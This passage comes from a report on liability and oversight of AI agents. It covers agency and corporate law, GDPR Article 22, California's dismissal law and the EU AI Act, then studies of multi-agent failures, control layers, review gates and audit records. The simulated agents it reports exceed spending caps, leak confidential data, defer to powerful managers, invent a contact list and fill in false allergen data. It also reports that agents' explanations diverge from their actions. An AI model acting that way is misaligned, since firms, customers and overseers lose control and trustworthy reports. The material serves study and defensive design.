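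The decision is weak precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, and Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats it as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Courts will probably still reach the same result, because the tribunal applied an ordinary rule about careless statements.

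### Limits the supplier can't see

Neither case involved software that exceeded its authority. Suppose a firm allows its software agent to spend up to €500 per order, and the agent buys €900 of toner from a supplier that doesn't know about the limit. If a human clerk had placed the order, the firm would usually have to pay, provided it had given the supplier reason to think the clerk was allowed to order toner.

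The result is probably the same for software, though the legal reasoning differs. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view the order comes from the firm itself, and the €500 limit is a private instruction that its tool failed to follow.

Clear internal rules on delegated authority may therefore give the firm no protection against claims from outsiders. The firm could tell its regular suppliers in writing that any order above €500 needs confirmation from a named buyer. A supplier that then shipped €900 of toner without asking for confirmation would have a much weaker claim.

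### Why software can't be a director

An operator answers for its software, and people must in turn answer for the operator. In Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, every director of a corporation must be a natural person. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director but allows another company to serve as well. In 2015 Parliament passed a stricter rule that would generally require all directors to be human, but a decade later no government had brought it into force. Software can't be a director under either UK rule because it is neither a human nor a company.

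In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board. Its human directors agreed to consider VITAL's analysis before investing, but this did not make the algorithm a director in law. Albania's decree on Diella set up a similar arrangement by making the prime minister responsible for the software.

A board can let software make most of a company's business decisions, because boards delegate such decisions all the time. But directors can't delegate their duty to supervise. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, to proceed after a fatal listeria outbreak. According to the complaint, the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A board that hands purchasing to software agents and never asks how often they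 make serious mistakes could face a similar claim.

In the UK, directors must also exercise independent judgement. A director who signs whatever the software proposes may breach that duty even when the proposals are good. These are general duties, and few rules go as far as the US market access rule, which requires a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's trading controls.

### Bayern's company without members

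Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, identified a possible way around the ban on software directors. It relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible kind of US company that doesn't need a board. Its owners are called members, and a contract called the operating agreement determines how it is run. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) describes a procedure that works roughly as follows:

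1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to doing whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers money or other property to the company.
4. The founder leaves, and the company carries on without members.

The LLC is already a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and sue. The program controls what the LLC does without becoming a legal person itself, and no member remains who could change the agreement.

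The arrangement depends on the LLC surviving the last step, which leaves it without members. Under the uniform act on which many states have based their LLC laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that the founder can override this rule in the operating agreement, because it isn't on the act's list of rules that an agreement can't change. If a court disagreed, the founder could create two LLCs and make each the only member of the other.

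Matthew Scherer disputes this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). A court that reads the act in light of its purpose could well refuse to let a company exist indefinitely without members, since legislators wrote it for businesses with owners. Under Delaware's LLC statute, a company that loses its last member also generally dissolves unless somebody takes over the membership within a set period. A legislature could also ban the scheme with a one-sentence provision.

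Lynn LoPucki is less confident that a ban would work. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he accepts that software could control a company in this way and warns that the arrangement would appeal to criminals, because the police would have nobody to arrest. States and countries compete for company registrations, so a company that one of them bans could register in another.

Bayern's reading of the uniform act is plausible, but an operating agreement can't remove the practical difficulties. Banks usually need to identify the people behind a company before they open an account. Suppliers can also refuse to deal with a company that has nobody to call when a payment fails.

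An ordinary firm has little to gain from the scheme, because its directors can give an agent almost the same control and keep the power to take it back. The risk to creditors of a memberless company isn't entirely new, because an ordinary company can also run out of money and leave its bills unpaid. But a court can question, disqualify or sometimes punish the people who ran an ordinary company, and these measures wouldn't deter a program.

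### When software decides about a person in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A dismissal or a refused loan would normally count. The rejection of a company's bid to supply toner would not, because the regulation does not protect companies.

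An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that an organisation can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

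In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

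The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have had little protection, because the lender would have been responsible for a decision it couldn't explain, and SCHUFA, which could have explained the score, would have had no duty to do so under this rule. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants may therefore be making decisions under Article 22, even if its customers make the final choice.

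In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

It's hard for an outsider to tell whether a reviewer actually evaluates the software's recommendations. A manager who accepts 95 of 100 may be approving them blindly, or the recommendations may be good. A court would learn more from what the manager read, how long the review took and whether the manager had the power to reject them.

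### California's law on dismissals

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on the use of software in discipline and dismissal. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, described it before the signing as the first such law in the United States. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* overstates the law by summarising it as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

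The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars an employer from relying *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer may rely *primarily* on one only if a person corroborates the decision with the data behind the recommendation or with other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. If the person can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The law covers any system based on AI or statistics whose scores or recommendations assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people, so it would almost certainly cover an agent that recommends dismissing somebody.

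Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer who handles 62 parcels an hour against a target of 80. A manager then has to confirm or reject the recommendation.

| What the manager does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Clicks "confirm" without opening the file | Unlawful, because nobody has corroborated the decision |
| Checks the scanner records and finds 62 parcels an hour | Lawful, if the packer also receives the required notice |
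| Learns that the packer's scanner was faulty for two weeks | The employer can't use the recommendation |
| Had already decided on dismissal after watching the packer work | The rules on corroboration and notice probably don't apply |

The notice must tell the packer that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed and corroborated the result. It must also name a contact for questions. The packer can then request a description of the personal data that the system used.

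The manager who checks the scanner records complies with the law even if the scanner was faulty, because those records count as corroboration. But a faulty scanner would put the same error in both the records and the recommendation. Asking the packer's supervisor would be a better check, which the law allows but doesn't require.

The law also doesn't define "primarily". If the software flags ten of 500 packers, and the manager investigates all ten carefully and dismisses four, the employer could argue that it relied primarily on the investigation. The four could reply that the manager would never have looked at them without the software. The law was not yet in effect when Luna dismissed an employee. Had it been, the employer could have argued that it did not rely primarily on the agent, because a person had steered the recommendation.

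Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer that keeps no record of the manager's review may therefore lose even if the review was thorough.

The enforcement provisions are weaker. The penalty is $500 per violation, although a court can also award punitive damages. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a provision that let workers sue for damages themselves. They also replaced the right to a copy of the last 12 months of data with a right to a description of it, in which an employee can't easily find errors.

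Legislators had already made the law narrower than a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). California employers can therefore let an agent reject applicants without the human check that the law requires for dismissals, though other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply.

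### The EU AI Act and systems built from other firms' parts

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include most software for choosing job applicants, evaluating or dismissing workers, and judging whether people can repay a loan.

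A firm that assembles its own system can be both its provider and its deployer. Suppose an employer in Lyon connects a general-purpose language model to a free harness and its own staff database, and uses the result to rank job applicants. None of the suppliers sold a recruitment system. The employer built one and put it into use, so it has both roles.

| What the firm does | Its role |
|---|---|
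| Buys a finished recruitment system and uses it as instructed | Deployer |
| Buys a general office agent and adapts it to rank applicants | Provider and deployer |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought | Provider and deployer |
| Assembles a recruitment system for its own use | Provider and deployer |

Providers face higher compliance costs than deployers. A deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell workers before using the system on them. A provider must also manage the system's risks throughout its life, write technical documentation, test its accuracy and complete a formal assessment before anyone uses it. A firm can take on all these duties by changing an office agent's purpose, which may require only a new set of instructions.

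The Act requires some suppliers to help such a provider. Companies that make general-purpose models must supply documentation to firms that build on those models. Suppliers of other components must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the provider needs, but this second duty doesn't cover most free, open-source components. The employer in Lyon may therefore have to document how its harness stores and shortens applicants' files, with no right to help from the harness's developers.

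High-risk systems must also allow effective human oversight. The provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

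The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision. An overseer who watches a recruitment system reject 300 applicants, and can halt it or reverse a rejection, may be enough. The Act is looser here than California's law, which requires a person to corroborate each dismissal based mainly on software. It is stricter about how the system is built, which California's law leaves to the employer.

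These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported that month, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the new date is 2 August 2028. Applicants still have some protection during the delay because Article 22 has applied since 2018. When the new duties begin, the maker of an agent like Mona, which screened applicants for a café in Stockholm, would probably be both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system.

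### Who pays for the wrong cake mix

Responsibility for a bad purchase depends mostly on older law and on contracts, because ordinary purchasing isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. For example, an EU bakery might let an agent order ingredients for up to €2,000 without approval. The agent might then switch to a cheaper cake mix that contains almond, as the seller correctly states on the third page of its data sheet.

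The bakery's harness, a free open-source program, passes only the first two pages of long documents to the model. The model receives no allergen information but fills in "no nuts" on the order form. The purchasing software, which the bakery rents from a vendor, checks the form against the bakery's allergen rules and approves the order. Nobody at the bakery reads the label on the sacks. A customer then has a severe allergic reaction to a cake whose label doesn't mention almond.

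The mix cost €1,800, recalling the cakes costs €45,000, and the customer's compensation comes to €25,000, a total of €71,800. The seller supplied what it had described, so the bakery has to pay for the mix. EU law makes producers liable for injuries from defective products, and a cake with an undeclared allergen is defective. The customer can therefore claim against the bakery without proving that anyone was careless, and the bakery can't use the fact that an agent chose the ingredient as a defence.

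The bakery can then try to recover some of the money.

| Party | Its part in the mistake | The bakery's chance of recovering money |
|---|---|---|
| Harness maker | The harness dropped the third page | Very poor, as open-source licences usually exclude liability |
| Model supplier | The model invented an answer | Poor, as standard terms usually disclaim accuracy |
| Software vendor | The allergen check relied on the agent's form | Best, if the contract promised a working check |
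| Bakery | It allowed new ingredients without approval and didn't read the sacks | None, as this share is its own |

Vendors often limit their liability to the fees a customer has paid. If the bakery pays €9,000 a year and the contract caps claims at that amount, the bakery still bears €62,800, or 87% of the loss, unless it has insurance. It could sue the harness maker or the model supplier for negligence, but many legal systems make it hard to recover purely financial losses from a company with which the claimant has no contract. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, but it lets injured individuals claim compensation and doesn't cover a bakery's recall costs.

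The bakery should arguably bear most of the loss. It alone decided that an agent could change the ingredients, and it knew that customers with allergies relied on its labels. A model supplier with millions of users could hardly have foreseen this case. This result also matches the view in the published comment on List's paper that the people who answer for a company should answer for its software.

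The bakery couldn't see that its harness was dropping pages, and the people who could fix this have little financial reason to do so. A supermarket chain might negotiate a higher liability cap or insist on a promise that the software reads documents in full, but a bakery usually has to accept the standard terms.

Even the bakery's claim against the vendor depends on evidence. If the bakery kept only the order form, it can show that the form read "no nuts" but not how that answer got there. The vendor can argue that its check worked correctly on the information it received. To answer that, the bakery would need the original data sheet, the shortened version that reached the model and the model's reply. The harness may have deleted the last two as soon as the order went through.

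## Methods for testing and authorising composite systems

A firm that has to answer for its software will want to test it before letting it spend money. Testing each part separately isn't enough, because two parts that each work correctly can still produce a wrong payment when combined.

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for €6,000, then a credit note for €1,200 because some of the goods arrived broken. The firm owes €4,800. Its invoice agent reads both documents, subtracts the credit and sends 4,800 to the payment program. The payment program treats any amount it receives as an invoice total, so it finds the open credit note, subtracts the €1,200 again and pays €3,600.

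Both parts did what their developers intended. The agent would pass any test of working out what the firm owes, and the payment program would pass any test on invoice totals. The fault is that "amount" means something different in each. A test of the combination would expose this only if it included an invoice with a credit note. If 2% of invoices have one, a test on 50 random invoices has a 36% chance of including no such invoice.

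### EAIR's simulated workplaces

In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) looked for failures of this kind among agents that divide up a firm's work. They define an interaction risk as the possibility that an interaction contributes to a serious violation of something the organisation needs to preserve, such as a spending cap. They count a failure only if they can identify where the agents interacted, explain how the interaction contributed, show that the violation happened and cite the log steps that prove it. A violation doesn't count if an agent breaks its own spending limit unaided.

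They list 13 risks in five groups, and built a simulated workplace to test one risk from each group.

| Activity | Risks | Failure tested | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating small decisions | Exceeding a shared limit; trading approvals; hoarding a resource | Several agents' payments to one customer exceed a cap | 47 of 60 |
| Reviewing | Deferring to rank; losing an expert's objection | A report repeats a powerful manager's false account of an outage | 24 of 120 |
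| Passing on information | Changing its meaning; omitting evidence; counting one source several times | An email misstates whether a discount has approval | 38 of 150 |
| Delegating | Exceeding the requester's permissions; leaving a check to nobody; taking over another role's decision | An employee receives confidential information | 70 of 90 |
| Assigning work | Choosing an unsuitable agent; rewarding exaggerated claims of ability | A contract goes to a reviewer who can't see company policy | 149 of 240 |

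Ten models took part in each test. With supplementary experiments, the total came to 1,158 runs.

In the payment test, five agents in roles such as support and billing handled one customer's complaints in turn. Each could pay up to $20 without approval, and the company handbook capped the total at $40 a quarter, but no software enforced the cap. In one run, the first three payments totalled $40. The billing agent looked up that total and paid another $10, and then the next agent saw the $50 total and paid $15. Both agents had the information they needed, but they also had targets for speed and customer satisfaction, and the simulation raised satisfaction when an agent paid more.

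In the outage test, the reviewing agents repeated the same false account in 2 of 120 runs when it came from an intern and in 24 of 120 when it came from a vice-president with power over them.

Ma and colleagues designed the workplaces to bring out failures, so these figures aren't estimates of how often agents fail in real firms. In the confidentiality test, for example, a specialist agent received an employee's question with no indication of what that employee was allowed to see. It could have asked but didn't in any of the 90 runs. However, the tool for asking was described only as a way to send a question to the agent that had delegated the task, so its usefulness for checking permissions wasn't obvious. The leak count also depended on the grading method. A language-model judge found leaks in 70 runs, while a search for the exact confidential text found them in only 32.

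As with the simulated businesses, the models' ranking depends on the test, and no model was safest in every one. Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information in one of nine runs but sent the contract to an unsuitable reviewer in 21 of 24. GPT-5.6 Terra leaked in six of nine and chose an unsuitable reviewer in four of 24.

The legal reviewer, the only one with access to company policy, caught the decisive clause in 84% of its reviews, while the generalist who received most of the contracts caught it in 35%. Later steps often limited the damage, however, and a contract passed final approval after every warning had disappeared in only six of 240 runs.

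### What the repairs achieved

Ma and colleagues also used agents to repair the workplaces. One agent read the log of a failed run and identified the step that needed a control. A second changed the software, and a third reviewed the change. The researchers then ran each repaired workplace 20 times. Across the five workplaces, the original failure recurred in three of 100 runs, all in the discount test.

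The repairs were mostly ordinary software controls. The payment system now added up everything the customer had received that quarter and refused any payment that would take the total above $40. US brokers must apply the same kind of cumulative limit to trading orders. In the confidentiality test, each request now had to carry the employee's identity and a list of the information they could see, and the software rejected requests without them.

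The violation rates for the cap before and after the repair, 78% and zero, are not directly comparable, because the first covers ten models and the second only GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had originally broken the cap in two of six runs. Still, if it had continued to fail a third of the time, the probability of 20 clean runs would have been about 0.03%. The evidence for the discount repair is much weaker. A system that still failed at the original average rate would have three or fewer failures in 20 runs about one time in five.

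The retests also show little about how useful the repaired systems are. All 20 contracts in the retest contained defects, and the repaired system escalated all 20, but so would a system that escalated every contract it received. A firm should include sound contracts in such a test and count how many pass without escalation. The confidentiality test counted an answer as a response to the task if it contained a single relevant keyword. New audits of the repaired workplaces reported 30 problems beyond those the tests targeted, and the researchers classed 14 of these as operational failures.

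### Checking a proposal before it takes effect

Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, propose putting checks like these in a single layer between an agent and the software that carries out its decisions. The layer treats the agent's output as a proposal and compares it with the company's policies, the limits of the agent's role, and private figures such as the lowest acceptable price. It then approves, revises, blocks or escalates the proposal, and records what it did.

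Suppose a shop won't sell a product below $90 and lets its agent refund up to $50.

| Agent's proposal | Result of the check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sell for $95 | Above the minimum price | Approve |
| Sell for $85 | Below the minimum price | Revise to $90 |
| Refund $70 | Above the agent's limit | Escalate to a manager |
| Promise free repairs for five years | No agent may offer this | Block |

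The price revision is the researchers' example, and the other rows are invented. Prices and refunds are easy to check if the agent has to submit them as numbers in a fixed format, as it did in the experiment. Commitments are harder to check because an agent can make one in an ordinary sentence. For example, a layer that checked only refund transactions wouldn't have stopped Air Canada's chatbot from wrongly offering a refund after travel.

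The layer can also enforce only the limits entered into it, so the $40 cap in the simulated company's handbook would have had no effect until somebody added it.

Shi and colleagues tested the idea on 50 simulated buyers designed to be difficult, such as ones who haggled relentlessly or refused to say what they wanted. The seller's minimum was $90, the buyer's maximum was $120 and the opening price was $180. With GPT-5.4 as the seller and no control layer, 94% of negotiations ended in a deal, but only 12% ended in a deal without breaking a rule. With the layer, 96% ended in a valid deal and no violation took effect.

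A separate comparison shows what each part of the design contributed.

| Version | Valid deal | Deal that broke a rule | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 6% | 94% | 0% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| Minimum price check only | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| All checks, blocking only | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Control layer without revision | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Full control layer | 94% | 0% | 6% |

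Instructions alone did not help. Blocking stopped every violation but lost 19 or 20 of the 50 sales, whereas revising the offers lost only three. Revision worked well here partly because a forbidden price can be changed to the nearest permitted one. A forbidden promise of free repairs usually has no close permitted substitute, so a firm whose agents mostly make promises would probably lose more deals or send more of them to staff.

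The layer also affected profit. The researchers scored each negotiation by

reward = max(0, price − 90) − 0.1 × number of rounds

With GPT-5.4, the average reward fell by about a third, from 26.95 to 18.39. It also fell with Gemini-3.1 but rose slightly with Qwen-3.5. Shi and colleagues argue that the lost profit came from deals that should never have happened. This is probably part of the explanation, and the formula even overstates the uncontrolled seller's performance, because it counts a sale at $60 as zero rather than as a $30 loss. But they acknowledge that fixed limits on offers can restrict legitimate bargaining when the opening price is far above what the buyer can pay. Comparing the profit on valid deals alone would help separate the two effects.

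The layer also appears to have had the advantage of knowing the buyer's budget, since the researchers treat prices above it as violations. A marketplace might have that information, but an ordinary shop wouldn't. The experiment also didn't test human review, because a fixed rule rewrote the offers that the layer escalated.

### Mapping agents, links and boundaries

A larger system may contain dozens of places where a check could go. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with a map of every agent and every link between them, where a link is any channel through which one agent can affect another. Shared files are links that are easy to overlook. In a public experiment called AI Village, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent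 four days searching for it.

The next step is to mark which organisation governs each agent. The most important feature of a link is how much governance the agents it connects have in common. This table applies the approach to a firm's purchasing system.

| Link | Common governance | Possible failure | Possible control | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent to the firm's payment agent | Complete, as the firm runs both | The payment agent acts on a request that nobody authorised | Check authority again before each payment | The firm |
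| Purchasing agent to a regular supplier's agent | A contract or a marketplace's rules | Each side attaches a different meaning to "deadline" | Agree on definitions and test the agents together | Both firms, or the marketplace |
| Purchasing agent to an unknown seller's agent | None | The firm can't establish whom it is dealing with | Verify every claim and limit what the exchange can commit the firm to | The firm, with help from any public standards |

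For each link, Reid and colleagues trace a path from the conditions that make a failure more likely, to the failure, to the harm it causes. Some controls prevent the failure and others limit the harm. Tests check whether those controls work, and all of them depend on basic records of which agent did what. Firms choose their own controls under the framework, because a control that is worthwhile for large payments may be excessive for booking a meeting room. A firm can therefore use the framework to find a link that has no control, but it still has to test whether the control it adds works.

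For such tests, Reid and colleagues recommend assembling the complete system in an isolated environment, starting with few agents and a limited set of actions. Testers then introduce faults, such as a delayed reply or a corrupted message, and check whether the system keeps them from spreading. In the invoice example, a tester could send a duplicate credit note, or delay the original until after payment.

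They also consider standard forms for messages between agents among the most valuable controls. In their example, an assistant asks a booking agent for flights to Sydney and a hotel for two nights. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket for a flight from the wrong airport. A form with an empty field for the departure airport would have made the booking agent ask where the traveller was leaving from.

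Forms may help less when the difficulty is knowing what to enter. In the discount test in *EAIR*, the customer record originally had no place to note that one manager liked the idea but the pricing committee hadn't considered it. Adding four fields did not help. Misleading emails appeared in 12 of 30 runs, up from nine. A rule that agents should prefer the less definite version when two records disagreed reduced the number to five. With so few runs, neither difference is conclusive.

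A firm's map can also go out of date even if the firm's own software doesn't change. If a supplier replaces its salesperson with a software agent, a system that the firm tested with people is now dealing with that agent, which the old tests don't cover.

### Asking an agent for its reasons

A manager who doubts an agent's decision may well ask it to explain. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, provide some evidence that such explanations can be a poor guide to behaviour. They paired 800 agents to play a foraging game that 764 people had played in an earlier study. Each player chose one of nine locations, and those with higher rewards carried a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the result. Each player then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner.

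Human players who gave more weight to their partner's outcome when choosing a location also tended to be less self-serving about credit and blame (correlation −0.25). Among agents the correlation was only −0.15, and it shrank to a statistically insignificant −0.04 after controlling for the distance between the partners' choices. An agent's account of who was responsible was therefore almost no use for predicting how far it would accommodate its partner.

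The agents' accounts were somewhat informative, since agents accepted more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. The human accounts were not very informative either, because a correlation of −0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation. All the agents ran on one older model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a foraging game is quite unlike choosing a supplier. The result is a reason to be cautious about agents' explanations, but it doesn't prove that those explanations are worthless.

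A firm can test an agent's explanation of its decision. If an agent reports that it chose a supplier for its early delivery, a reviewer can swap the two suppliers' delivery dates and rerun the decision several times. If the agent still picks the same supplier, delivery probably wasn't the deciding factor. Reid and colleagues warn that even the reasoning a model writes before it acts may not match what it does, but they still consider that reasoning one of the best tools for monitoring agents. Reviewers can use it to decide what to check first.

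### An approval gate with too much to approve

Firms often respond to doubts about an agent by sending more of its decisions to people. But reviewers have limited time, so a gate that escalates more decisions can end up stopping fewer errors. The number it stops is

decisions × error rate × share of errors escalated × share of those caught

Reid and colleagues describe the problem but give no error rates for reviewers, so the following figures are assumptions. An agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, of which 3%, or 30, are wrong. Two reviewers each have five hours a day, for a total of 600 minutes. A six-minute review catches 90% of errors, longer reviews catch no more, and shorter reviews catch proportionally fewer. The gate escalates the most suspicious decisions first, so the first 100 contain far more errors than the last 100.

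| Share escalated | Reviews a day | Minutes per review | Errors escalated | Share caught | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 6 | 15 | 90% | 13.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 6 | 18 | 90% | 16.2 |
| 20% | 200 | 3 | 24 | 45% | 10.8 |
| 50% | 500 | 1.2 | 27 | 18% | 4.9 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.6 | 30 | 9% | 2.7 |

The gate works best when it escalates 10% of decisions, which exactly fills the reviewers' day. If it escalates 20%, the reviewers see six more errors but have half as long for each review, and they catch about five fewer. If a person has to approve every decision, 27 of the 30 errors get through. The firm would catch just as many by picking 100 decisions at random and reviewing them properly.

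The best share to escalate depends on how quickly reviewers lose accuracy. If a three-minute review caught 70% of errors instead of 45%, escalating 20% would stop 16.8 errors, slightly more than escalating 10%. The firm could also hire two more reviewers, which would restore six-minute reviews at 20% and stop 21.6 errors. A legal requirement for human oversight doesn't give reviewers more time. Handing the approvals to a lead agent reintroduces the weakness of Anthropic's shop manager, which usually agreed with the agent it supervised.

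To measure the real figures for a particular firm, Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the decisions awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 18 of 40, the catch rate is 45%. The firm must run the test under its normal workload, since reviewers will do better when they are less busy, and must make sure that no planted error becomes a real payment. It can then set a maximum number of reviews per person. When the queue exceeds that number, the system should slow down or pause less important work rather than shorten the reviews.

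Reviewers also lose skill if they only approve decisions. Reid and colleagues therefore propose leaving some decisions entirely to people. The firm can then compare these decisions with the agent's.

### The records behind one payment

Suppose the supplier complains that it received €3,600 instead of €4,800. An auditor would need these records to find out why.

| Question | Record | What it shows |
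|---|---|---|
| What did the agent read? | The original documents and the text that reached the model | An invoice for €6,000 and a credit note for €1,200 |
| What did the agent send? | The exact message and the definition of each field at the time | An amount of 4,800, with no definition of "amount" |
| What did the software do? | Each calculation, with the versions of the model, instructions and programs | Two subtractions of the same €1,200 |
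| Who had authorised such payments? | The spending limit, the person who set it and the result of each check | A payment within the limit |
| Did anyone review it? | The reviewer's name, what they saw, how long they took and what they decided | An approval based only on the final figure |
| What happened afterwards? | The bank's confirmation and any correction | A payment of €3,600, with €1,200 still owed |

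The message between the agent and the payment program is the most useful record here, and a firm that logs only inputs and final payments wouldn't have it. Each running agent also needs its own identity, linked to a named person responsible for it. If five agents share one login, the firm can't tell from the log which one sent the message.

If the agent writes an explanation after the complaint, the auditor should treat it as new evidence with its own date and keep it separate from the records made at the time.

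More records don't guarantee a better audit. Shi and colleagues report that their layer produced 13.58 log entries per negotiation, compared with 7.36 without it, but this count doesn't show whether the entries include the one an auditor needs. The format of the audit also matters. When Ma and colleagues required an auditing agent to cite the exact steps behind each finding, 80 of its 81 findings had citations that led to real steps in the log, compared with only 42 of 87 when the same model wrote its findings as free text. Somebody still has to read the cited steps, because a real step may not support the conclusion.

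A firm can test its records before a supplier complains. Reid and colleagues recommend regularly giving reviewers a completed case and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. If the records of this payment are good enough, a reviewer who has never seen the system should be able to find the second subtraction without asking the developers.
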